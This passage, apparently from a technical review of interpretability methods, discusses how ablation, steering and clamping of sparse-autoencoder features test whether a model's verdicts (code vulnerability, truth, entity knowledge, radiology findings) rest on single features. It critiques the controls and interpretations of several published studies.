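Because of self-repair, a feature can contribute heavily to the model's decisions about findings even though ablating it flips no verdicts. Suppose a "missing length check" feature contributes 2 to a margin of 1.5. If later layers didn't respond, removing the feature would take the margin to −0.5 and flip the verdict. If they make up 1 of the 2 points, the margin falls only to 0.5 and the verdict stands, so the feature isn't necessary for it.

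This differs from the redundant toy verdict, where both features were already active and either was enough. In practice the two cases can look the same, because an ablation leaves the verdict unchanged in both.

Holding later components at their values from the unedited run can separate a feature's own contribution from those components' response to its removal. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues fixed the eight backup heads at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing all later components would isolate the feature's direct effect on the answer. It would also hide any influence the feature normally has through later layers, so it complements ordinary ablation but cannot replace it.

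A harder problem is to find a backup that does nothing until something else fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the unedited model, even if the experimenter knows its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, with the main components present and with them removed:

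growth = effect of ablating the candidate after the removal − effect of ablating it before

Gong and colleagues measure each effect by its size across all possible next words. An irrelevant component has little effect either time, so its growth is near zero, while a backup's growth is positive. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by growth separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the unedited model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

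The method worked less well in 12 further tests on four groups of heads. Growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the experimenter to know the main components already, and Gong and colleagues tested it on attention heads rather than SAE features. Still, an experimenter can easily apply the idea to features by ablating the one that seems most important and then retesting the remaining candidates, since some that did nothing the first time may now flip the verdict.

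The four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested also provide unusually strong evidence that a verdict can be concentrated in one or two neurons. In Llama 3 8B the core is a single neuron. Giving it the value it had on the opposite statement lowered the combined margin for a true and a false statement from 7.78 to 3.67, a fall of 53%. In the other three models, swapping two neurons removed 54–57%. These figures include any compensation that took place, so the neurons' direct contributions may be larger. But even in these models, the remaining margins were still well on the correct side on average, so the typical verdict would probably have survived losing its most important neuron.

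### Ablating a vulnerability detector

The study of Gemma-2-2b by Al Atiiq and colleagues comes closest to testing the running example here, a verdict about a C function. They conclude that vulnerability detection is localised rather than distributed. Their main evidence comes from ablating parts of the model on functions it had judged correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. They replaced the activations of whole layers with their averages over the dataset, and set the activations of smaller components to zero.

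| Removed | Correct on vulnerable functions | Correct on safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Removing layer 11 made the model miss nearly all the vulnerable functions it had previously caught. Removing only 20 neurons from layer 7, about 0.2% of that layer, made it miss half of them. These were the neurons whose activity differed most between vulnerable and safe functions.

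However, Al Atiiq and colleagues use "localised" to mean something much looser than "in one feature". As further evidence, they traced the components involved in one buffer overflow and found that 1,597 of 9,944 were active, which is only 16% but still a great many components. They did not ablate any of the 20 neurons alone, so the result for the whole group doesn't show whether one neuron accounts for most of the effect or each contributes a little, as they would if the verdict summed weak evidence.

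Al Atiiq and colleagues also give no comparison with ablating 20 random neurons from the same layer, so the 49-point fall has no baseline. They seem to have tested the neurons on the same functions they used to select them, which could exaggerate the effect.

A general shift towards "safe" could explain several rows of the table. If an edit lowers every margin by the same amount, the model will miss vulnerable functions and remain correct on safe ones, even if it can still tell them apart. The results for layers 6 and 10, the 20 neurons and the attention head look much like this. The shift can't be uniform, since the model switched to "vulnerable" on a few safe functions, but it may account for most of the fall.

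Zero ablation of the neurons may even have introduced such a shift. Suppose a neuron averages 0.50 on vulnerable functions and 0.25 on safe ones. Setting it to zero puts it below its average on safe code, which is a dose of −3 for a pair with those two values. The edit then removes the neuron's information and also adds evidence for "safe". Mean ablation, which would set this neuron to 0.375, would have been a fairer test.

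The model may have leaned towards "safe" from the start. The percentages in the table fit a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. The full dataset had 236 of each, so if the sample includes every function the model judged correctly, the unedited model detected only 35% of the vulnerable functions and recognised 94% of the safe ones. Its "vulnerable" verdicts could then have had margins so small that almost any disturbance would reverse them. Al Atiiq and colleagues report accuracy, not margins, so this is a guess. Measuring how well the margin ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones after each ablation would distinguish a uniform shift towards "safe" from a loss of information, because a uniform shift leaves the ranking unchanged.

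Layers 7 and 11 show a different pattern. Without layer 11, the model was wrong on 94% of vulnerable functions and 35% of safe ones. If every error was the opposite verdict, it called 35% of safe functions "vulnerable" but only 6% of vulnerable ones. A shift towards "safe" cannot produce this, and neither can a simple loss of information, which would make the two rates about equal. The damaged model may have relied on another difference between the groups, such as length, or many of its answers may have been neither "vulnerable" nor "safe". In either case, the ablation probably did more than remove a signal about vulnerability.

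Removing an entire layer could easily cause damage of this kind, since every later layer was trained to use its output. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes a related problem in a different type of network, where ablating a component also removed a path that other computations shared. Both losses were then attributed to the component. Ablation can therefore overstate a component's role as well as understate it.

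Testing the model without layer 11 on unrelated questions would help distinguish general damage from a specific effect, as would comparing the removal with a random edit of equal size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing each block of an image model with random changes of the same size and position. It shows that compensation by other blocks depended on what the removed block had computed, not merely on the size of the disturbance.

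Al Atiiq and colleagues also injected a signal instead of removing one. They averaged the activations of safe functions, inserted this average into runs on vulnerable functions, and counted how often the verdict changed to "safe". It changed in fewer than 20% of cases in layers 0 to 9, and the rate peaked at just over 45% in layer 14. The reverse edit, from vulnerable to safe functions, needed a much larger multiplier to reach similar rates. With a multiplier of 8, the effect was still concentrated in layers 12 to 16.

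This is reasonable evidence that the middle layers hold information the verdict depends on. But the edit changes the activation along a direction that combines every difference between average safe code and the function being tested, so it cannot isolate a single feature. Even at the best layer, more than half of the verdicts did not change at the standard strength.

The injection results also make the layer ablations harder to interpret. If layers 6 and 7 matter because they carry the evidence of a flaw, inserting average safe activations there should remove much of that evidence. But this insertion flipped fewer than 20% of verdicts, while mean ablation of the same layers eliminated 72% and 81% of the model's detections. The comparison is rough because the edits differ in several ways, but it fits the suspicion that the ablations damaged the model generally.

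Finally, one ablation contradicts the mechanism that Al Atiiq and colleagues propose. They argue that the model detects signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and answers "vulnerable" when it detects none. They base this on attention heads, including the one in layer 0, that focus more sharply on safe code, which they call safety detectors. If the layer 0 head worked this way, silencing it should make the model call more code vulnerable. Instead the model missed 38% of the vulnerable functions and stayed correct on 95% of the safe ones. The head may well affect the verdict, but apparently not as a safety detector.

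### Single features in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) ablated individual SAE features and included the controls missing from the vulnerability study. The model sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as Boeing 737 or Dash 8, with 92% accuracy. This task differs from deciding whether to report something, but the test of localisation is the same.

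The SAE has 8,192 features and covers the last stage before the classifier, where the model represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid of activations. It explains 99.8% of the variance in those activations. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent recognisable parts, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he took the 50 image patches where it was strongest and set the feature to zero, first at each patch alone and then across the whole grid. He also zeroed random features, and compared every result with a run on the SAE's unedited reconstruction. In a separate test, he blurred the corresponding part of the photograph.

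| Edit | Average fall in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero at one patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero everywhere | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero everywhere | 0.001 | 0% |
| One patch blurred | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Surrounding 3 × 3 patches blurred | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 patches blurred | 1.106 | 4.5% |

None of the 400 ablations in the grid changed a prediction. Ablating the selected features shifted the margin about a hundred times as much as ablating random ones, but the shift was still tiny compared with what was needed to change a prediction.

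Self-repair is an unlikely explanation because, after the edited stage, the model only averages the grid and applies its final classifier, with no later attention layers or MLPs to compensate. Zero ablation is also fairly mild for features that represent specific aircraft parts, since most images don't contain those parts. The simplest explanation is that other features carried enough evidence for the verdict.

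The blurring test supports this. Blurring a single patch lowered the margin by 0.623, over five times as much as deleting the feature everywhere. Blurring cannot remove more of a feature than deleting it does, so most of the blur's effect must have come from other features. When Sharma blurred the larger area, the feature probably accounted for only 2 or 3% of the effect. The feature correctly marked a part of the image that mattered to the classifier, but the classifier relied mostly on other features there.

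The eight features may not be typical, since Sharma picked them for being easy to recognise and not for their effect on the output. Searching the other 8,184 by measured effect might have found stronger ones. He also ablated the features only one at a time, so the results don't show how many it would take to change a prediction.

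## Steering along a direction

Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the model's activation:

new a = a + αd

Many papers write h for the activation, so the formula often appears as h + αd. The experimenter chooses α and adds the same αd for every input. Clamping instead adds (c − z)d, which depends on the feature's current strength z. The table compares steering and clamping for a feature that raises the decision margin by 0.4 per unit of strength.

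| Strength before | After steering with α = 3 | Change in margin | After clamping at 5 | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +1.2 | 5 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 5 | +1.2 | 5 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 8 | +1.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | +1.2 | 5 | −1.2 |

Steering moves every input by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between inputs that clamping erases in this feature. It is therefore similar to lowering the model's threshold for reporting a finding. If the margin keeps rising by 0.4 per unit of α, the model starts reporting a finding in a sound function with a margin of −1 once α exceeds 2.5, and in one with a margin of −4 only once α exceeds 10.

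Steering makes the model more likely to report a flaw, but by as much for flawed functions as for sound ones, so the model still ranks the functions in the same order. A direction that only makes the word "vulnerable" more likely would change the same answers as one that represents evidence of a flaw.

### One feature or the average of many

The direction d can come from a single SAE feature. It can also come from averages: the experimenter takes the average activation on functions the model calls vulnerable and subtracts the average on functions it calls safe. The result is a class-mean direction, u. Writing each activation as the SAE's sum of features gives

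u = (z̄₁ − z̄₁′)d₁ + (z̄₂ − z̄₂′)d₂ + … + (z̄ₘ − z̄ₘ′)dₘ + (ē − ē′)

where z̄ and ē are averages over the "vulnerable" functions and z̄′ and ē′ are averages over the "safe" ones. The bias is the same in both and cancels. Every feature whose average strength differs between the classes enters the sum, weighted by that difference, and so does any difference in the reconstruction error. If vulnerable functions tend to be shorter, u also contains features for length.

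A class-mean direction can flip a verdict that no single feature controls. In the summed toy verdict, each of the 20 features has strength 1 on flawed functions and 0 on sound ones, so u is d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀. If later layers read each strength exactly, adding αu to a sound function gives a margin of −4 + 6α, which is positive once α exceeds two thirds. Adding αd₁ alone would flip the verdict only with α above 13. A modest push along u also flips the redundant and joint toy verdicts, and would flip a verdict with only one carrier, so flipping a verdict with u is no evidence that it sits in one feature.

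A class-mean direction exists for any two groups of inputs, so the fact that u is a single direction is little evidence that the model uses one feature for the verdict, even though a dictionary containing u would have a single feature for it. An experimenter who suspects one feature can split u into that feature's term and the sum of the other terms, and steer with each part separately. In the summed toy verdict with α = 1, the first feature's term moves the sound function's margin from −4 to −3.7, and the remaining 19 terms move it from −4 to 1.7.

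### Eleven or twelve flips out of twelve

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, steered yes-or-no verdicts with class-mean directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model whether 80 objects, such as a camel, a whale and a violin, are found in the desert. For each object, they recorded how adding the question changed the last token's activation after the final layer. Each model's direction was the average change for objects where it answered "yes" minus the average for those where it answered "no", whether or not the answers were correct.

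They built a second direction for the ocean and a third for a short story in which a man called Bob rides a desert animal in Egypt. The question is whether the animal could be the object named. The fourth direction was for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model obey an attacker, and used about 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets.

The test used 12 neutral items, such as "piano" and "calendar". Before steering, every answer was "no" except Gemma's answer about one object in the desert. The table shows the number of "yes" answers after steering and gives the length of the steering vector as a fraction of the activation's length.

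| Question | Llama, push of 0.3 | Llama, push of 1.0 | Gemma, push of 0.3 | Gemma, push of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the desert? | 2 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Found in the ocean? | 0 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Could it be Bob's animal? | 2 | 12 | 12 | 5, and 7 invalid |
| Prompt injection? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, and 12 invalid |

Each of the first three directions, at a suitable strength, changed 11 or 12 of the 12 answers from "no" to "yes", but the prompt-injection direction changed none. At the larger strength, Gemma stopped giving a valid answer to that question.

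The flips are weaker evidence than they seem because the edit comes after the last layer. After that, the model only rescales the activation and computes each word's score as a weighted sum. A direction that separates objects the model is about to answer "yes" for from those it is about to answer "no" for probably contains a component that simply raises the score of "yes". Llama's desert and Bob directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, so such a component cannot make up most of both. But when the push is as long as the activation, a small component may be enough to flip the answer. Testing the desert direction on the ocean question, and testing random directions of the same length, would help settle this, but the paper reports neither test.

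When LeVi and colleagues let the models write freely about the neutral items, the directions added a mention of the concept to at most two of the 12 texts. This also suggests that the directions act mainly on the answer and hardly change how the model represents a piano. Half of the 12 test items were also among the objects used to build the directions, but this probably matters little because nearly every answer flipped.

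Steering's failure on prompt injection is the more interesting result, because this is the only one of the four questions that resembles a decision to report a finding. LeVi and colleagues suggest that the "no" is more entrenched here and that the verdict is not a single direction at this point in the model. The claim about direction looks too strong. The scores of "yes" and "no" are weighted sums of the rescaled activation, so the difference between the two sets of weights is a direction that must favour "yes" over "no". The class-mean direction evidently was not close enough to it.

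One reason may be that the prompts varied much more than the objects did. The paper measures the error from using a question's average effect in place of its effect on each input, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the activation alone. The error for prompt injection was 0.97 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, against 0.59 to 0.83 for the other questions. When a question affects each prompt differently, the average describes none of the effects well. A class-mean direction can therefore fail because the average is poor, so its failure alone does not show that a verdict is distributed.

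### Two features for known and unknown names

A single SAE feature can also have a large effect. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the decision that Che and Li later tested with clamps, which is whether Gemma 2 answers a question about a film, song, city or basketball player or declines. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each SAE feature in each layer they then computed

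separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

and did the same with the signs reversed to find features for known names. They ranked features by their worst separation across the four kinds of name and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best feature in each ranking became the "unknown" and the "known" feature. Features from the middle layers separated the names best.

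Ferrando and colleagues steered with each feature at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. On 100 questions about unknown names of each kind, steering with the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model gave a birth date for an invented athlete it had previously declined to discuss. For comparison, they also steered with ten random features in the same layer at the same strength.

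They then tested the unknown feature by removing it. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is more thorough than ablating the feature at one layer, because later layers can't restore the signal. However, it may affect more than this feature, since any feature whose direction overlaps with it also loses part of its signal.

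Steering also changed how the model processed the name. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering along the unknown feature reduced their attention to the name, even for known names, and steering along the known feature increased it. So the unknown feature's direction does more than make refusal words more likely.

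Che and Li found no clear effect at ordinary strengths when they clamped what are probably the same two features. Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the activation itself, which may explain much of the difference.

The effect also depends on the form of the question. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model, "Are you sure you know" a given name, and compared the scores of "yes" and "no". Steering moved the difference between them in the expected direction, but for unknown names the known feature moved it only slightly. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know. A feature that strongly affects refusals may therefore affect an explicit answer about the same matter much less. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model.

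### Steering findings in chest X-ray reports

Medical reports are a more realistic test because each one involves many decisions about what to mention. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a middle layer and used GPT-4o to describe each feature from the text that activated it. They checked how well each description predicted when the feature would be active. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale where random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

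The researchers selected a set of the well-described features for steering. They added each feature's direction, scaled by α = 10 or −10, at every token and compared the steered reports with the originals for 7,906 examinations. A language model judged whether the intended content had changed and whether anything else had changed.

In one example, the model first reported that there was no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). When steered with a feature for pleural effusion, it reported a small effusion on the left. But it also changed its description of a shadow in the same lung from a possible infection to more likely a partial collapse.

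Such side effects were common. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. For the pleural effusion feature, 27.4% changed both as intended and in other ways. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change noticeably. For at least three features, more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways and almost none changed as intended. One of these features represented notifying a doctor by telephone, and steering with it added a collapsed lung and a second effusion to one report.

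If steering along a feature for telephone calls can make the model report a collapsed lung, then a new finding after steering is weak evidence that the feature represents that finding. But some apparent failures come from the test itself, because positive steering cannot add an effusion to a report that already describes one, and negative steering cannot remove a finding that the report never mentioned. Bouzid and colleagues found that features with a strong intended effect in one direction usually had one in the other direction too, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 67 features.

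Nooralahzadeh and colleagues edited many features together to reduce errors in reports. They began with about 500 features per layer whose average strength differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They ablated each feature separately while the model wrote reports on 100 held-out X-rays, and counted the change in each type of error with GREEN, an automatic scorer that compares a report with a radiologist's. They marked a feature for suppression if removing it reduced errors, and for boosting if removing it increased them.

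The final edit zeroes the suppressed features, doubles the boosted ones and adds a fraction of the resulting change to the activation. This differs from a + αd because the change depends on each feature's current strength. In RadVLM, one of the three models, the fraction was 0.2, so a suppressed feature lost a fifth of its strength and a boosted one gained a fifth. The edit covered four layers. The table gives the errors on 3,314 test X-rays.

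| Type of error in RadVLM's reports | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| All types, including comparisons with earlier X-rays | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The steered model missed fewer findings but added 1.7 false findings for each one it recovered. The GREEN score still rose from 27.7% to 28.8%, because a recovered finding both adds a match and removes an error, while a false finding only adds an error. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards more complete reporting, which is fair, but it also looks much like a lower threshold for reporting anything. The trade-off was better on X-rays from another collection, where the same edit reduced missing findings by 850 and total errors by 713.

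They argue that no single direction controls false reports. Of the 500 features they tested in layer 16, 100 reduced false findings when removed and 397 increased missed findings. Eighty features did both, but about 79 would do so if the two effects were unrelated. The count of 80 is therefore no evidence for a special group of features that trade one error for the other and might set the model's willingness to report. The results show that a small change to many features can alter what a model reports, and that one should count false findings and missed findings separately.

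### Does clamping work better than adding?

Comparisons of the two methods give conflicting results. The largest, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests how well different methods make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept into their answers. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

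| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Adding a class-mean direction | 0.239 |
| Adding an SAE feature's direction | 0.165 |
| Adding the SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Class-mean directions did better than single SAE features, as one would expect if a concept involves many features. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the class means came from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE features in the third row had automatic labels that were often poor. But better labels may not have helped much. In the last row, Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, which raised the average AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

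Wu and colleagues used addition for these results. They also tried clamping the SAE features, which worked worse on average. Clamping did better than addition in an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which a clamped feature made the model talk constantly about the bridge. In that attempt, clamping an Eiffel Tower feature in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B made the model mention the tower more than adding the feature's direction did, without making the text less fluent.

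Adding the vector worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The best results came when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation in that layer. Weaker additions did little, and stronger ones soon produced repetitive nonsense. The right strength also varied with the prompt. At α = 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its response to a request for business ideas showed no clear effect. At α = 11, the business ideas included the Eiffel Tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was gibberish.

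Clamping and addition differ less than the disagreement suggests. When a feature is at zero, clamping it at c and adding c times its direction are the same edit. An Eiffel Tower feature is at zero on almost every token of an ordinary prompt, so the methods diverge mainly once the model starts writing about the tower. The feature then activates on its own, and addition pushes it above c, while clamping holds it at c. This may be why clamping did less damage in that experiment. It does not explain the benchmark's result, which may come from the choice of models, concepts or strengths. The experiment's one concept in one model is also much weaker evidence about averages than the benchmark's 500 concepts in two models.

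Neither comparison settles which method is better for testing a verdict, because both measure whether a model writes about a concept over many tokens, and a verdict may be only one token long. For a feature that is already active on some inputs, the choice depends on the question. Clamping shows whether the model can still tell flawed functions from sound ones when the feature has the same value for both. Steering shows how far the margins move when a vector of known size is added, which makes it easier to compare directions.

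### Steering when ablation finds nothing

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character and the characters it plays. In *Many Are My Names*, they argue for steering over ablation because ablation can miss features that matter. If a dictionary splits a concept among several features, or several features carry the same signal, removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, so later layers can recover at one position what the ablation removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew to be connected with it.

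Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so the other copies do not hide its effect. Danilov and colleagues steered each feature at every token, in both the positive and negative directions, by twice its highest observed strength. They generated 72 texts per feature, 12 in each of six groups that differed in prompt type and steering direction, and used a language model to look for a consistent change. They kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the effect in two or more groups.

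The redundant toy verdict supports their argument, since raising either feature flips the answer while ablating either one changes nothing. Steering also avoids self-repair, because it removes nothing for later layers to replace.

But steering can also miss features. Pushing along one feature, however hard, doesn't flip the joint toy verdict while the other feature is at zero. In the summed verdict, pushing along a feature by twice its ordinary strength raises the margin by only 0.6, far too little to flip the verdict.

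The main objection is that steering pushes the model's activations outside their normal range. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose the size of their push by convention, to make the effects easy to read. They therefore draw conclusions from the kind of effect and its consistency rather than from how it grows with α. This is reasonable for describing what a feature's direction can do. But as with the extreme clamps of Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error feature, even a perfectly consistent effect does not show that the model normally uses the feature for a verdict.

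Negative pushes need particular care because, like negative clamps, they can take a feature outside its natural range. Danilov and colleagues found features that made the text more literary when pushed positively and more like the assistant when pushed negatively, which are not obvious opposites. So a negative push that turns "vulnerable" into "safe" is poor evidence that the verdict depended on the feature, and it cannot replace ablation.

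In a separate experiment, Danilov and colleagues used weaker steering and a stricter control, which would also suit a test of a verdict. They computed a class-mean direction between answers given as the assistant and answers given in character. They then steered with individual features, at a quarter or half of the typical peak strength, and measured how far later activations moved along that direction. Any feature that already points partly along it will produce some movement, even if the model makes no special use of the feature. To estimate this passive effect, they steered with 40 random features and fitted a line that predicts the movement from the overlap between a feature's direction and the class-mean direction. They counted only movement beyond the line as evidence that the model makes special use of a feature.

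To study a verdict about code, the experimenter could build the class-mean direction from functions the model calls vulnerable and functions it calls safe, then measure the change in the decision margin instead of the movement. A candidate feature that merely overlaps with this direction would shift the margin about as much as random features with the same overlap. One that shifts it much more would be a better candidate for further tests, particularly if the excess also appears at strengths the feature reaches on real code.

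## How many features it takes to flip a verdict

When ablating one feature leaves a verdict unchanged, an experimenter can ablate larger and larger groups of features and see at what size verdicts start to flip. Plotting the flip rate against group size gives a cumulative ablation curve. The curve can show that a handful of features control the verdict together, which single-feature tests would miss.

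### Building the curve

The experiment has four steps:

1. Rank the features on discovery data, for example by gradient attribution.
2. On new inputs, ablate the top feature, then the top 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each group contains the previous one. Record the flip rate and the average decision margin at every size.
3. Do the same with random groups of equal size, drawn from features that are active on those inputs.
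4. Remove a whole direction, such as the one a probe uses to tell the two verdicts apart, and record that flip rate too.

If t is the direction, with length one, removing it means

new a = a − (t · a)t

The result is a useful reference point, but it does not set an upper limit on the effect of ablating features. Removing t subtracts a small part of every feature that overlaps with it, and of the reconstruction error. Ablating a feature removes its whole contribution, including the part orthogonal to t, which may also affect the verdict.

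The cumulative curve also depends on how the features are ranked. If it takes the top 200 features to flip most verdicts, a better ranking might have found 20 that do the same. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose even 16 features from a dictionary of 16,384, too many to check. The curve therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of features needed.

### What the shape of the curve suggests

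A curve is steep when ablating the top one or two features flips most verdicts, while ablating random groups of the same size flips almost none. Those top features then control most verdicts on these inputs, but others may matter just as much. For example, the joint toy verdict flips when either of its two features is ablated, so ranking one of them first gives a steep curve that doesn't show the other's effect.

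A gradual curve suggests that many features each contribute a little. In the summed toy verdict, each ablation lowers the margin by 0.3. If the starting margins for such a verdict were spread evenly between 0 and 6, each ablation would flip another 5% of the inputs, and the curve would be a straight line. The experiment on repeated words in Gemma-2-2b gave a gradual curve.

Feature splitting can also produce this line, because each ablation then flips the verdict only on the functions that its feature covers. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can ablate the features one at a time and measure the share of functions whose verdict flips at least once. This share will be close to the flip rate for the whole group if the features are split, and much smaller if their evidence is summed (5% against 100% in the example above).

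A curve that stays flat and then jumps suggests redundancy, because the verdict doesn't change until the last copy of the evidence is gone. It can also mean that all the inputs started with similar margins.

The curve can rise and then fall. Suppose four features each add 1 to the margin for "vulnerable", three others each subtract 1, and a constant adds 0.5.

| Features ablated | Margin | Verdict |
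|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | vulnerable |
| 1 supporting | +0.5 | vulnerable |
| 2 supporting | −0.5 | safe |
| All 4 supporting | −2.5 | safe |
| All 4 supporting, 2 opposing | −0.5 | safe |
| All 7 | +0.5 | vulnerable |

An experimenter who tested only the full group of seven would conclude that these features do not matter. This can happen whenever a ranking uses absolute effect size, because it puts supporting and opposing features in the same list. Ranking the two groups separately avoids the problem.

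### True-or-false verdicts in Gemma-2-9B

Tiwari and colleagues carried out most of these steps on a real verdict. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and translations, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They took the activations from layer 20 at the last token of the prompt. The SAE for that layer has 16,384 features. Their probe was a truth direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98.

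Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely their directions align with the truth direction, and again by the average size of the margin's gradient along each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although that is still far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. They call the features near the top of both rankings the shared set.

They also trained a selection method that accounts for how strongly each feature is active. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature so that the weighted features reproduce the probe's reading, and a penalty keeps most weights low. The table compares groups of 16 features with the whole direction. The right-hand column gives the relative change in the activation's position along the truth direction.

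| Removed | Flip rate | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 features from the shared set | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | 100%, by definition |

The model always answered "True" or "False" after these ablations, so the flips do not come from broken output. The size of the edit also does not explain why some sets of features flipped more verdicts than others. The shared set flipped twice as many verdicts as the features most aligned with the probe, even though it made up only 5.7% of the activation's length and they made up 13.9%.

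The weaker rankings probably do worse because they ignore how strongly each feature activates, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues' suggestion that the shared set does better because its features are both active and aligned is doubtful, since neither ranking measures activity and the gradient ranking barely correlated with it (0.07). They did not test gradient attribution, which takes activation strength into account and might have flipped more verdicts.

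The results came out in the same order on statements that had not been used to rank the features, but the gap was narrower. On these statements, 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of verdicts, 28 features ranked highly only by the probe flipped 8.5%, and random features flipped 1.0%.

### Why the curve turns back

Larger sets of shared features flipped more verdicts, but only up to a certain size. A set of 54 flipped 26.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the shared features cumulatively, in order of importance, the flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with all 126.

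They attribute the fall to features of opposite sign, as in the example with seven features. Both of their rankings use absolute values, so the list can mix features that support "True" with features that support "False". The average margin of "True" over "False" fits this account. It fell from 2.28 to 0.10 over the first 96 ablations, then climbed back to 1.87 over the last 30. (The paper once calls this the probe's margin but treats it as the model's confidence, so it is presumably the decision margin.) The average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout. The average margin was therefore near zero at the peak because many margins had moved well below zero while others remained well above it, not because the model was undecided between the two answers.

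If the explanation is right, ablating the last 30 features alone should push the margin towards "True". Tiwari and colleagues do not report this test, so some of the rebound could instead come from later layers responding to the ablations.

They also conclude that the features responsible for the effect rank near the top, but the margins do not fit this very well. The last 30 features raised the average margin by 1.77, almost as much as the first 96 had lowered it (2.18). The lowest-ranked features therefore had a larger net effect per feature, although some of the first 96 may cancel each other out.

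### How much of the verdict the truth direction carries

Tiwari and colleagues read their results as evidence that the truth direction affects the model's verdicts and that this effect is concentrated in the shared features. Sixteen features, about 0.1% of the dictionary, flip two thirds as many verdicts as removing the whole direction does. The features chosen by activation-aware selection flip nearly as many as removing the direction does.

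The flip rates support the claim that ablating a small group of features can flip about as many verdicts as ablating the direction. It is less clear that the shared features act through the direction. Ablating them moved the activation only 4.9% of the way to having no component along it. If their effect came from that component, such a small change should flip far fewer verdicts than removing it completely. Unless larger changes on individual statements cancel out in the average, most of the shared features' effect probably comes from the parts of their directions that the probe does not detect. This would also explain how ablating 96 features can flip 31% of verdicts when ablating the whole direction flips only 18.1%.

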